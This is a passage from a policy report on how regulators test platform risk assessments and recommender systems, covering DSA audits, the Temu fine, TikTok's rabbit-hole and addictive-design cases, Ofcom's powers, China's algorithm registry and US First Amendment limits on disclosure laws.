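In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on whether these services had properly assessed and reduced their systemic risks. The Commission was already investigating all four services. EY declined to judge 14 provisions for Facebook alone, explaining that the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors to take this approach. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

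Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows an auditor to skip assessing a duty because a regulator is investigating the platform's compliance with it. EY couldn't cite a lack of access either, since it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. The public probably loses more from this practice than the Commission, which can gather its own evidence. The Commission's investigations take years, and meanwhile nobody else with inside access publishes a view on whether the platform is complying.

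X's first auditor, FTI, published negative opinions on X's compliance with parts of Articles 34 and 35 even though the Commission had opened proceedings. It found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have assessed the data risks separately but didn't produce the document. FTI also objected to X's treatment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which borderline posts stay up but reach fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to consider that leaving such posts up could also create risks.

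X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might eventually disagree with them. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, another member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. KPMG's figures for that year show that X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation.

The switch was legal, and some other EU audit regimes require companies to change auditors regularly. But it shows how payment could influence auditors even if nobody asks for a favourable opinion, because the platform chooses who does the next audit. The DSA does bar auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, selling the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, or keeping the same client for more than ten years in a row. Auditors can also point to the negative overall opinions they have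 given most of their clients, but those opinions rest largely on concrete duties, where a breach is hard to overlook and fairly cheap to fix. On the most open-ended duties, FTI was the only first-round auditor to give a negative opinion, and it lost the client. *Beyond the Checkbox* mentions several alternatives, including compulsory rotation and state-funded auditors, either of which would remove the platform's power to replace a critical auditor with a milder one.

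### Temu's borrowed facts

Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, became a very large platform in May 2024. That same month BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, filed complaints about unsafe goods on the site. The Commission opened formal proceedings that October, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026. This was the first final decision to punish a company for a poor risk assessment.

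The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about e-commerce instead of evidence about its own service, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal items. It also didn't properly consider how its recommender system, or its programme for paying influencers who promote products, could spread those items.

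The first fault may well have led to the second. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of the chargers sold online in Europe are dangerous, but 20% of those on one marketplace are. If that marketplace uses the sector average, it will understate its own risk tenfold, and readers won't be able to tell from its report. Someone would have to buy chargers from the marketplace and test them to find the error.

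The Commission paid an independent organisation to test selected products from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and product safety authorities had also recorded high rates of non-compliance. The tests covered only selected products, so they can't establish what share of everything on Temu is illegal, but they were enough to show that Temu's estimate was far too optimistic. Temu could have run similar tests itself.

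An audit might have caught the problem sooner, but Temu had published no audit report by December 2025, when the other platforms' second-round reports came out.

Temu called the fine disproportionate and, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), objected that the decision concerned its first assessment and didn't reflect its current systems. The 19-month delay between the opening of proceedings and the fine is a weakness of the process, but the Commission had also examined an interim assessment from 2025.

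Temu had until 28 August to submit an action plan for repairing its risk assessment. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the Commission backed the plan on 26 October. Three weeks later the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Temu, this time under Article 35. These concern what Temu does about the risk of illegal products, whereas the plan dealt with how it assesses that risk.

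The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) sets out the Commission's criticisms. Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, and often doesn't check the reports it gets. Its moderation focuses more on listing information and Temu's own terms than on product safety. Traders whose stores Temu closes can keep selling through other stores. Temu had classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but didn't prioritize them in physical checks, so it seems to have described the risk correctly without acting on it.

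These findings are provisional, and Temu can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it again. Outsiders can't judge the findings closely yet. Rijo (2026) points out in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* that the Commission's announcement gives no figures, only phrases such as a "very small share" of products and "a large number" of infringements.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

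The Commission's case against TikTok deals more directly with how a feed works. A "rabbit hole" forms when someone watches a few videos on a subject and the recommender system shows them more and more of the same. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced this risk for videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Most of these videos break no rules and are harmless individually, but the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of them.

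Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that TikTok discussed "Concentrated Content" in its 2025 risk assessment and accepted that repeated viewing may harm people's well-being even if every video is within the rules. TikTok placed this risk in a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks". It rated the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as "likely", which together gave a medium-high inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards). It rated the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) as medium.

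The main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The table lists TikTok's ratings and safeguards, the support Isola found for them, and the evidence that would have tested each one.

| TikTok's rating or safeguard | Support in the assessment | Evidence that would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The inherent risk is medium-high | A single rating for a category that also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use | A separate rating for repeated recommendations, based on what users see after a first video |
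| Dispersion limits repetition | A statement that TikTok adjusts its "risk tolerance" to the latest information | The amount of repetition TikTok allows, and how often feeds exceed it |
| Safeguards reduce the risk to medium | Removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges | The number of similar permitted videos users see, with and without dispersion |
| Tools let users change their feeds | The number of people who used them | How much their feeds changed, and for how long |

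Using removal counts is the clearest mistake, because dispersion acts on videos that TikTok permits, not the ones it removes. A teenager's next 200 recommendations might include 60 videos about sadness, two of which break the rules. TikTok would remove those two. Dispersion might cut the other 58 to 15 if it works well, or leave them all if it fails. The removal count is two either way, so it can't help anyone decide whether the risk has fallen to medium.

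TikTok may have had better evidence. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which revealed that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Leaving children in such a group is hard to defend. But with this group, TikTok could have compared its feeds with everyone else's and measured what the changes achieved. A/B tests are well suited to measuring a harm that depends on what each person's own feed contains, though they are poor at detecting damage to an election.

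To assess outcomes, the Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design, concentrating on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm, which supports the view that a regulator can establish what a feed does without explaining every step of how it works.

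TikTok has not yet responded to these findings, and they may change. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes its conclusions hard for independent researchers to check. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, doesn't provide a second opinion on the earlier assessments either, because it gave no opinion in the first round due to the Commission's investigation.

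### Ratings without measurements

If the Commission is right about TikTok, both Temu and TikTok rated a risk without measuring it. Temu used facts about other companies, and TikTok used facts about a different safeguard. A reader can't tell from a "medium" rating alone whether the company ran an experiment or only discussed the risk in a meeting.

The Commission has made a similar complaint about Meta, calling its assessment of under-13s on its services "incomplete and arbitrary". This view is also preliminary. The complaint concerns the same weakness as Meta's definition of reasonable certainty. A company that relies on the ages people type in will find few children under 13, because those children have a reason to lie.

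Both companies also paid little attention to their recommender systems. Article 34 requires a platform to say how its own design affects each risk, which is the part of the assessment that would explain a feed. Temu didn't properly examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. TikTok acknowledged that recommendations can narrow what people see, but gave limited information on how often this happens or how far it goes.

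Slaughter and May (2026), a London law firm that represents platforms, argues that the duties are vague and rely on self-incrimination, because a company must report why its service is dangerous and then wait to learn whether the Commission thinks it has done enough. The argument has some merit, since the Commission has used Temu's own list of high-risk products against it and has done the same with a risk that TikTok had described. Lawyers might therefore advise other companies to disclose less in their assessments.

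After the Temu fine, advising a company to write little would be risky, since Temu was fined because its assessment contained too little. A company now has reason to fear the Commission if it writes too little or if it admits a risk and does nothing about it. Its safest course is to measure the risk and act on the result, which is what Articles 34 and 35 were supposed to achieve. But companies will still be tempted to write vague assessments as long as they expect nobody to test them. Auditors have the access to test them every year but have mostly left this to the Commission, which has completed one such case since the duty took effect in 2023.

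## Regulators' powers to question and inspect

The Commission can test a company's risk assessment using legal powers that researchers lack. It can demand data and explanations at any time, order a company to preserve records, and search its offices. Companies therefore probably explain their feeds to the Commission in more detail than to anyone else. Their answers are confidential, though, so outsiders have to judge these powers mostly by what the Commission does next.

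### The Commission's powers

Very large platforms have two duties under the DSA that apply even when nobody suspects a breach. Article 40(1) requires a platform to give the Commission, or the national coordinator in the country where it is based, the data they need to check its compliance. Article 40(3) requires it to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms if either regulator asks.

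The second duty requires much more than a published list of ranking parameters. Regulators can ask how the system works, why the company designed it that way, and how the company tests what it does. Companies don't have to explain the system's effects under this duty, but the data available under Article 40(1) may reveal them.

Articles 67 to 69 and 72 add powers that the European Commission has likened to those it uses in antitrust cases.

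| Power | What the Commission can do | Largest fine, as a share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Data and explanations (Article 40(1) and 40(3)) | Demand data, and an account of how algorithms work and how the company tests them | 6%, as for other breaches of the Act |
| Simple information request (67) | Ask questions that the company may decline to answer | 1% for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
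| Information request by decision (67) | Order the company to answer by a deadline | 1% for a bad answer or none, plus daily payments |
| Interview (68) | Question anyone who consents | None for refusing |
| Inspection (69) | Enter offices, copy records and have staff explain the algorithms | 1% for refusing, plus daily payments |
| Monitoring (72) | Order access to databases and algorithms, and order the company to keep documents | 1% for disobeying |

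The Act limits the daily payments to 5% of average daily turnover. A company that takes in €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, would owe at most €5 million for each day it failed to comply. Peers instead describes the limit as 5% of annual turnover per day, which would use up a year's turnover in 20 days.

The fines for bad answers look low beside the fines for the breaches those answers might hide. A company that expects an honest answer to cost it the full 6% would pay 7% if it lied and the Commission found out. On money alone, it would gain by lying unless it put the chance of discovery above about 86%. This overstates the temptation, because real fines have been well below the maximum and a company caught lying would suffer in other ways. But the Commission clearly needs some way to check the answers it gets. Article 67 helps by letting it also question other businesses that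 may know something, including the platform's own auditor.

If a company has never studied the matter a regulator asks about, Cohen and colleagues think the regulator should be able to order new research, such as a series of A/B tests on whether a design manipulates users. The DSA doesn't expressly give the Commission that power.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in Seville in 2023, supplies much of the technical expertise. Its data scientists and social scientists help the Commission interpret risk assessments and companies' answers, and run tests on the platforms. The Centre advises the Commission's enforcement staff, who build the cases. Outsiders can rarely tell what the Centre contributed to a particular case.

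### From a question to a result

The European Commission's powers have worked fastest when it asked for a single document that should already have existed. On 17 April 2024 it gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the risk assessment for its TikTok Lite Rewards scheme. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April, according to the Commission's list of enforcement actions, it opened proceedings, issued a formal decision demanding information and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the scheme two days later and made binding commitments in August. The missing assessment was itself a breach, so the Commission could get this result without understanding TikTok's feed.

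Questions about how feeds work have taken much longer to produce results. On 2 October 2024 the Commission asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok for details of their recommender systems, including the parameters they use and their role in spreading risks to elections and mental health. That December, after Romania's presidential election, it opened a case on TikTok's handling of election risks, but it had issued no findings by 6 November 2026. It opened proceedings against Snapchat in March 2026. YouTube had received five information requests by then and faced no proceedings. Outsiders can't tell whether its answers satisfied the Commission or officials are still working through them.

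### X's recommender system

On 17 January 2025 the Commission, which had been investigating X since December 2023, made three demands of the company. According to EU Reporter, X had to hand over internal documents on its recommender system and any recent changes to it by 15 February, and preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. The Commission also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*, reported that the Commission was examining the prominence X gave to certain accounts. Engadget's *The EU wants to know just how X’s recommendation algorithm works* quotes the Commission's aim of "direct fact-finding on content moderation and virality of accounts".

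The documents gave only X's own account of its feed, but API access let the Commission check that account against how widely posts actually spread. The preservation order addressed unreported ranking changes, which had undermined the Facebook election study. X could still change its ranking, but it had to keep the records.

The public outcome so far is more investigation, since the December 2025 fine concerned other parts of the case. According to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*, the Commission widened the preservation order in January 2026 to cover Grok and extended it to the end of that year. Later that month it opened a second investigation, into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform, including its use to make sexualised images of real people. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender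 systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also announced that the older inquiry into X's recommender system would now cover X's switch to a Grok-based feed. According to Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, the Commission planned to request more information and to conduct either interviews or inspections.

By 6 November 2026, nearly 22 months after the three demands, the Commission had published no findings on X's recommender system. It had not disclosed what X handed over or whether X granted the technical access. The delay doesn't prove that X obstructed the investigation, since officials also had to keep up with changes to the system. X replaced its feed in January 2026, so the documents due in February 2025 describe the old one. They could still support a fine for a past breach, but they are of little help in deciding what X should change now.

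### TikTok's addictive design

The case against TikTok's "addictive design" has gone further. In February 2026, two years after opening proceedings, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk that people would use the app compulsively. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the evidence:

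- TikTok's risk assessment reports
- its internal data and documents
- its responses to several information requests
- the scientific research on the subject
- interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

Each of these sources makes up for a weakness in another. Research can show that endless scrolling may lead to compulsive use, but not how people use TikTok. TikTok's internal data can show that, and comparing the data with the company's risk assessments reveals what the assessments left out. The Commission says TikTok disregarded how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. These measures matter because two teenagers can both average an hour a day while one watches after school and the other at 2 a.m.

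The Commission also judged TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. Anyone with a phone can confirm this, but checking whether people then keep scrolling requires TikTok's usage records, and the Commission has published no figures from those. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute until the Commission or TikTok publishes usage figures.

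In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. The list of evidence in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) is almost word for word the same as the one for TikTok. The two investigations may have followed the same steps, but readers can't tell from a standard list which document or study supports which criticism.

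Julian Morgan, in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), thinks both cases have a weak legal basis. A regulator may punish a company only under a rule clear enough to follow, and the DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention autoplay or infinite scroll. The Commission could have issued guidelines first, as it did on the protection of minors. Morgan suspects the Commission is using the findings to push the companies to settle before a court can test the law. He agrees that compulsive use is a serious harm.

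His objection is strongest against the remedies. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", and those steps are hard to derive from a duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The findings on risk assessment look easier to defend. Article 34 names both recommender systems and mental well-being, so Meta had fair warning that it should study how its feeds affect people who can't stop scrolling.

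Morgan expects no final decision on TikTok before 2027, because the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine against X. It has since taken only 10 months with Temu and 13 with AliExpress. At that pace, a decision on TikTok would come between December 2026 and March 2027. However, those two cases concerned illegal goods, where harm is easier to prove.

### The evidence the Commission cites

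The table covers the Commission's main decisions and preliminary findings from December 2025 to November 2026. Public summaries may omit evidence, so a blank cell means only that the published accounts don't clearly mention that type of evidence. For final decisions and settlements, the table includes evidence cited at the preliminary stage.

| Date | Case | Company documents or answers | Company's risk assessment | Outside research or experts | Regulator's own tests | Complaints or national authorities |
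|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Dec 2025 | X: fine of €120 million | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| 5 Dec 2025 | TikTok: binding commitments on its advertising archive | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| 6 Feb 2026 | TikTok: addictive design (preliminary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| 26 Mar 2026 | Four pornography sites: access by minors (preliminary) | | Yes | | | |
| 29 Apr 2026 | Facebook and Instagram: children under 13 (preliminary) | | Yes | | | |
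| 28 May 2026 | Temu: fine of €200 million | | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| 10 Jul 2026 | Facebook and Instagram: addictive design (preliminary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| 20 Jul 2026 | AliExpress: fine of €550 million | | Yes | | | |
| 24 Jul 2026 | TikTok: minors' public accounts (preliminary) | | | | | |
| 6 Nov 2026 | TikTok: "rabbit holes" (preliminary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Nov 2026 | Temu: measures against illegal products (preliminary) | Yes | | | | |

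The Commission cites its own tests in only three of the eleven cases. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* reports that officials tried out the search tool in TikTok's advertising archive. For Temu, they paid an outside body to test products. The "rabbit hole" case is the only one in which they combined internal documents with tests of what a feed recommends. According to Martin, officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years building the tools for such investigations, so later cases against other feeds may go faster.

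Some of the blanks are almost certainly gaps in the summaries. The Commission fined AliExpress partly because traders could dodge its product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, according to the Commission's announcement, quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. Somebody must have tried this, or found it in AliExpress's records. The Commission also criticised the pornography site XNXX because it "misrepresented or did not consider" its meetings with children's rights groups, in the words of Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission preliminarily found XNXX in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Officials could have learned what happened from the groups or from notes of the meetings.

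The role of complaints is also hard to trace. Both entries in the last column refer to national authorities, and none of the summaries clearly credits a user or campaign group. Yet the consumer federation BEUC had complained about Temu five months before the Commission opened its case. Complaints may influence which companies officials investigate more than they help prove a breach.

What officials learn can also shape new laws. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals, such as watch time, when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that their TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

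### Ofcom's powers in the UK

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has some powers that the Commission lacks. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require a company to generate information it doesn't already hold. It can also watch remotely, in real time, while the company demonstrates an algorithm or runs a test that Ofcom has specified. Being able to specify tests comes close to the power Cohen and colleagues recommend, which is to order experiments. If Ofcom had been investigating TikTok's "dispersion" models, it could have told the company to run the feed with and without them while it watched the results.

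Ofcom can also commission a report from an outside expert, called a "skilled person". Ofcom appoints or approves the expert, and the company pays. This avoids the main weakness of the DSA's audits, which is that platforms choose their own auditors.

The penalties are also heavier. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, even if the company's only offence is failing to answer a request properly. Ofcom can make people attend interviews, whereas the Commission needs their consent. If Ofcom asks, a company must name a senior manager responsible for its answers. Some offences, such as knowingly giving false information, can lead to prison.

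Ofcom's best-known fines for inaccurate answers came under an earlier law on video platforms. In July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million for supplying inaccurate data on how many people used its parental controls. Ofcom had planned to publish the data in a report for parents and had to take it out. In March 2025 it fined the company behind OnlyFans £1.05 million. The company had told Ofcom that its age-checking software challenged anyone who looked younger than 23, but it was set to 20.

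Ofcom could act in both cases because it had asked for a number. It is much easier to disprove a claim that the setting was 23 than a claim that the company "takes age checks seriously". However, both companies reported their own errors, and Ofcom might not have discovered them otherwise.

Ofcom also struggles to enforce its powers against companies with no presence in the UK. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring an information request. By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in a US court.

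### China's algorithm registry

Regulators in the EU and the UK mostly choose whom to question, whereas China requires companies to file an explanation without being asked. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes every large feed. A company must file within ten working days of launching such a service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then has 30 working days to process the filing and issue a number, which the company must display.

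Each filing has a public part and a confidential part. The public part names the company, product and type of algorithm, and describes in general terms the algorithm's purpose and how it works. The regulator published the first 30 entries in August 2022. According to the entry for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, the app infers users' interests from what they click, comment on, like and dislike. This description would fit most of Douyin's competitors and is about as informative as Meta's public descriptions of its feeds.

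The confidential part includes a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety. The official template covers the data, the model, the risks the company has identified and its safeguards. It also covers how the company intervenes in the results, which is useful to know about any feed because rules added by hand are the easiest part to change. Outsiders cannot judge how well companies answer. Obtaining a registration with false material carries a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (around €12,000), though the authorities can also suspend a service or cancel its registration.

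The 2022 rules listed generative systems among the algorithms they covered, and in 2023 China required filings for public chatbots and similar AI services. These services also need a security assessment before launch, for which the regulator wants test results as well as descriptions. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of answers were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it was supposed to answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

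The pass mark lets an official tell at once whether a developer has met it, and European regulators have nothing comparable for feeds. The last requirement prevents a model from passing the refusal test by refusing everything. But the pass mark's value depends on the test questions, and many of them are there to enforce censorship. A model can therefore score well by avoiding criticism of the government and still be dangerous in other ways.

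Little is known about what officials do with the filings. They have used the filing process to control which services may launch, and had approved 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration ran a campaign against abuses of recommendation algorithms, including rigged lists of trending topics and feeds that trap people in narrow interests. It told companies to inspect and correct their own systems. The filings would have been an obvious place to look for likely offenders, but the authorities haven't disclosed whether they used them.

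## Free speech, trade secrets and privacy as limits

American officials couldn't copy all of these powers, because the US Constitution limits what a government can force a company to say. Under the DSA, platforms must explain their content rules and count the posts they remove, using common categories that include harmful speech and damage to elections. California passed a similar requirement in 2022, but X persuaded an appeals court to block its main parts.

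The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects companies' freedom of expression and freedom to run a business, but legislators may limit both if the limit is proportionate to a public aim. In November 2025 the EU's General Court applied this test when Amazon contested its designation as a very large platform. The court accepted that the DSA's extra duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to run its business, but found the interference justified by the risks that such large services pose.

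### The American tests

Under the First Amendment, forcing someone to speak is suspect for much the same reasons as silencing them. Companies have this protection as well as individuals. How hard a disclosure law is to defend depends on the kind of statement it requires:

| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
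| Intermediate scrutiny | Most other rules on commercial speech | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than it needs to |
| Strict scrutiny | Required statements on a particular subject that aren't commercial | The law serves a compelling interest, and no less restrictive law would do |

The first test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require him to disclose the possible costs because this was a plain fact about the terms of his service.

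A requirement to disclose facts can still fail in court if it is too burdensome. Florida's 2021 social media law required platforms to give a "thorough rationale" for every post they removed. A federal appeals court found this requirement probably unconstitutional, noting that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter. Even at ten seconds each, the explanations would have taken about 2.8 million hours to write. The DSA also requires a reason for each removal, and platforms comply by having software choose from standard reasons.

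### Content policies in California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587) required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. Each company had to say whether its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and a few similar categories and, if so, provide the definitions. It also had to describe its policies on each category and report how many posts it had flagged. A company that gave false information or left out required information could be fined up to $15,000 per violation per day.

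California argued that it was asking only for facts, which would help people decide where to get their news. A company that had a definition of misinformation only had to repeat it, and a company without one could say so. The trial judge agreed in December 2023, reasoning that a true statement about a company's policy doesn't become controversial just because the policy deals with a controversial subject.

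The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, took the opposite view in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the reports weren't commercial speech, since they advertised nothing and X had no economic motive to write them. The reports would also reveal a company's opinions, for example on whether posts about election fraud count as misinformation. The judges thought California's argument would justify too much. A list of the managers' political affiliations might also help people choose a platform, but a state couldn't demand one as if it were an ordinary product fact.

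The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the law could survive it. The judges mentioned two narrower alternatives, without promising that either would be constitutional. A company could say whether it moderates a category without defining it, or publish a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. Both would be poor explanations, because readers would have to guess the company's rule.

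X and California then settled. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative site, quotes the resulting declaration of 25 February 2025 that three provisions violated the First Amendment. Those provisions covered the definitions, the policies on the listed categories and the counts of flagged posts. X hadn't appealed the requirement to post its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether California could require a description of how automated moderation works, because that requirement doesn't refer to any contested category.

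New York passed the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which is closely modelled on California's law. X sued again in 2025, but this time it lost. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026), Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026, ruling that the law only requires companies "to speak truthfully about their offerings".

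The two results are hard to reconcile. New York is in a different federal circuit, so Cronan didn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but he is a trial judge and an appeals court could still overrule him. New York has also defended a related law that makes platforms adopt a policy on hateful conduct. Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reports that in June the state's highest court found that law probably constitutional, because companies don't have to use the state's definition. California had made almost the same argument about AB 587, but the Ninth Circuit treated it as irrelevant.

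The Supreme Court may eventually have to choose between these views. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), the law professor Eric Goldman points out that the Court has increasingly signalled that it regards all compelled corporate speech as commercial, which would help the states. But according to AEI, a conservative think tank, Justice Clarence Thomas has called on the Court to reconsider *Zauderer* because he thinks the test gives too little weight to free speech.

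### Whether a feed is speech

The Supreme Court's main decision on feeds, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned 2021 Texas and Florida laws that stopped platforms from removing certain posts. The Texas governor defended his state's law by saying that social media companies were trying "to silence conservative viewpoints and ideas" (Fortune, 2024). The companies replied that choosing what to publish is a form of expression, as it is for a newspaper editor.

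The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of services and situations the laws covered. But a majority agreed with the companies that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content rules to a feed.

The Supreme Court didn't decide whether states can require general reports on moderation. The Texas and Florida laws required such reports, and appeals courts had upheld those parts under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit distinguished them from AB 587 because they required platforms to disclose how they moderate and to provide overall statistics, without naming categories such as misinformation. A state that wants to know how a feed works would be wise to copy that wording.

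The majority also left open how the First Amendment applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets it decide which posts qualify. X's rebuilt feed raises both issues, since a trained model makes the predictions and Grok labels the posts. A company with such a feed can't easily argue in court that its ranking expresses its opinions while telling a regulator that nobody at the company chose the results.

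### Training data and frontier models

The first big test for AI developers is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train generative AI systems. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts twelve required topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether the developer paid for it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work.

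xAI sued at the end of December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to talk about how it builds Grok, so the court should apply strict scrutiny, and that the law is too vague. California replies that the summaries are factual product disclosures, which help people compare systems and judge where a model's biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about products. The brief argues that xAI hasn't shown an undue burden on its speech.

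In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, although to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

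xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing on 18 November how far the state's power to demand information goes. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still had to publish the summaries. Even a win for xAI at this stage would only suspend the law against the company while the trial court decides whether it is constitutional.

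The summaries published so far are very general. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and names broad sources, such as public material, partners, users and synthetic data. xAI's is similar. Rivals probably learn very little from these summaries, and regulators learn about as little from them as from Meta's descriptions of its feeds. If California insists on more detail, the summaries will become more useful, but xAI's objections will become stronger.

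Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the state laws on frontier models. Nobody appears to have challenged those three in court by early December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect only in January. The federal government may be willing to support such a challenge, since its Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems in April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a court had ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

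### The safest wording

US courts might strike down an American version of the DSA's risk assessments, as another Ninth Circuit case suggests. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code required online services to report on whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 the court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on which lawful content was harmful. Requiring a risk assessment like Temu's, which concerned dangerous chargers and toys, would be easier to defend than requiring one like TikTok's, which concerned sad but lawful videos.

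Taken together, the cases suggest this order, with the most exposed wording first:

| What a law demands | Example | Position in US courts |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on contested categories | How do you define misinformation? | Blocked in California, upheld by a trial judge in New York |
| Opinions on harm from lawful content | Could this feature show children harmful posts? | Blocked in California |
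| Counts based on contested categories | How many posts did you flag as extremist? | Blocked in California with the definitions |
| General facts about a product | What kinds of data did you train the model on? | In force in California, appeal pending |
| Facts about tests and incidents | How often did the model complete the task, and under what conditions? | Largely untested for AI, but probably the safest |

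The third row shows that a demand isn't safe just because it asks for a number. The number of posts flagged as extremist depends on how the company defines extremism. By contrast, people who disagree about AI policy can still agree that a model completed 14 of 50 hacking tasks.

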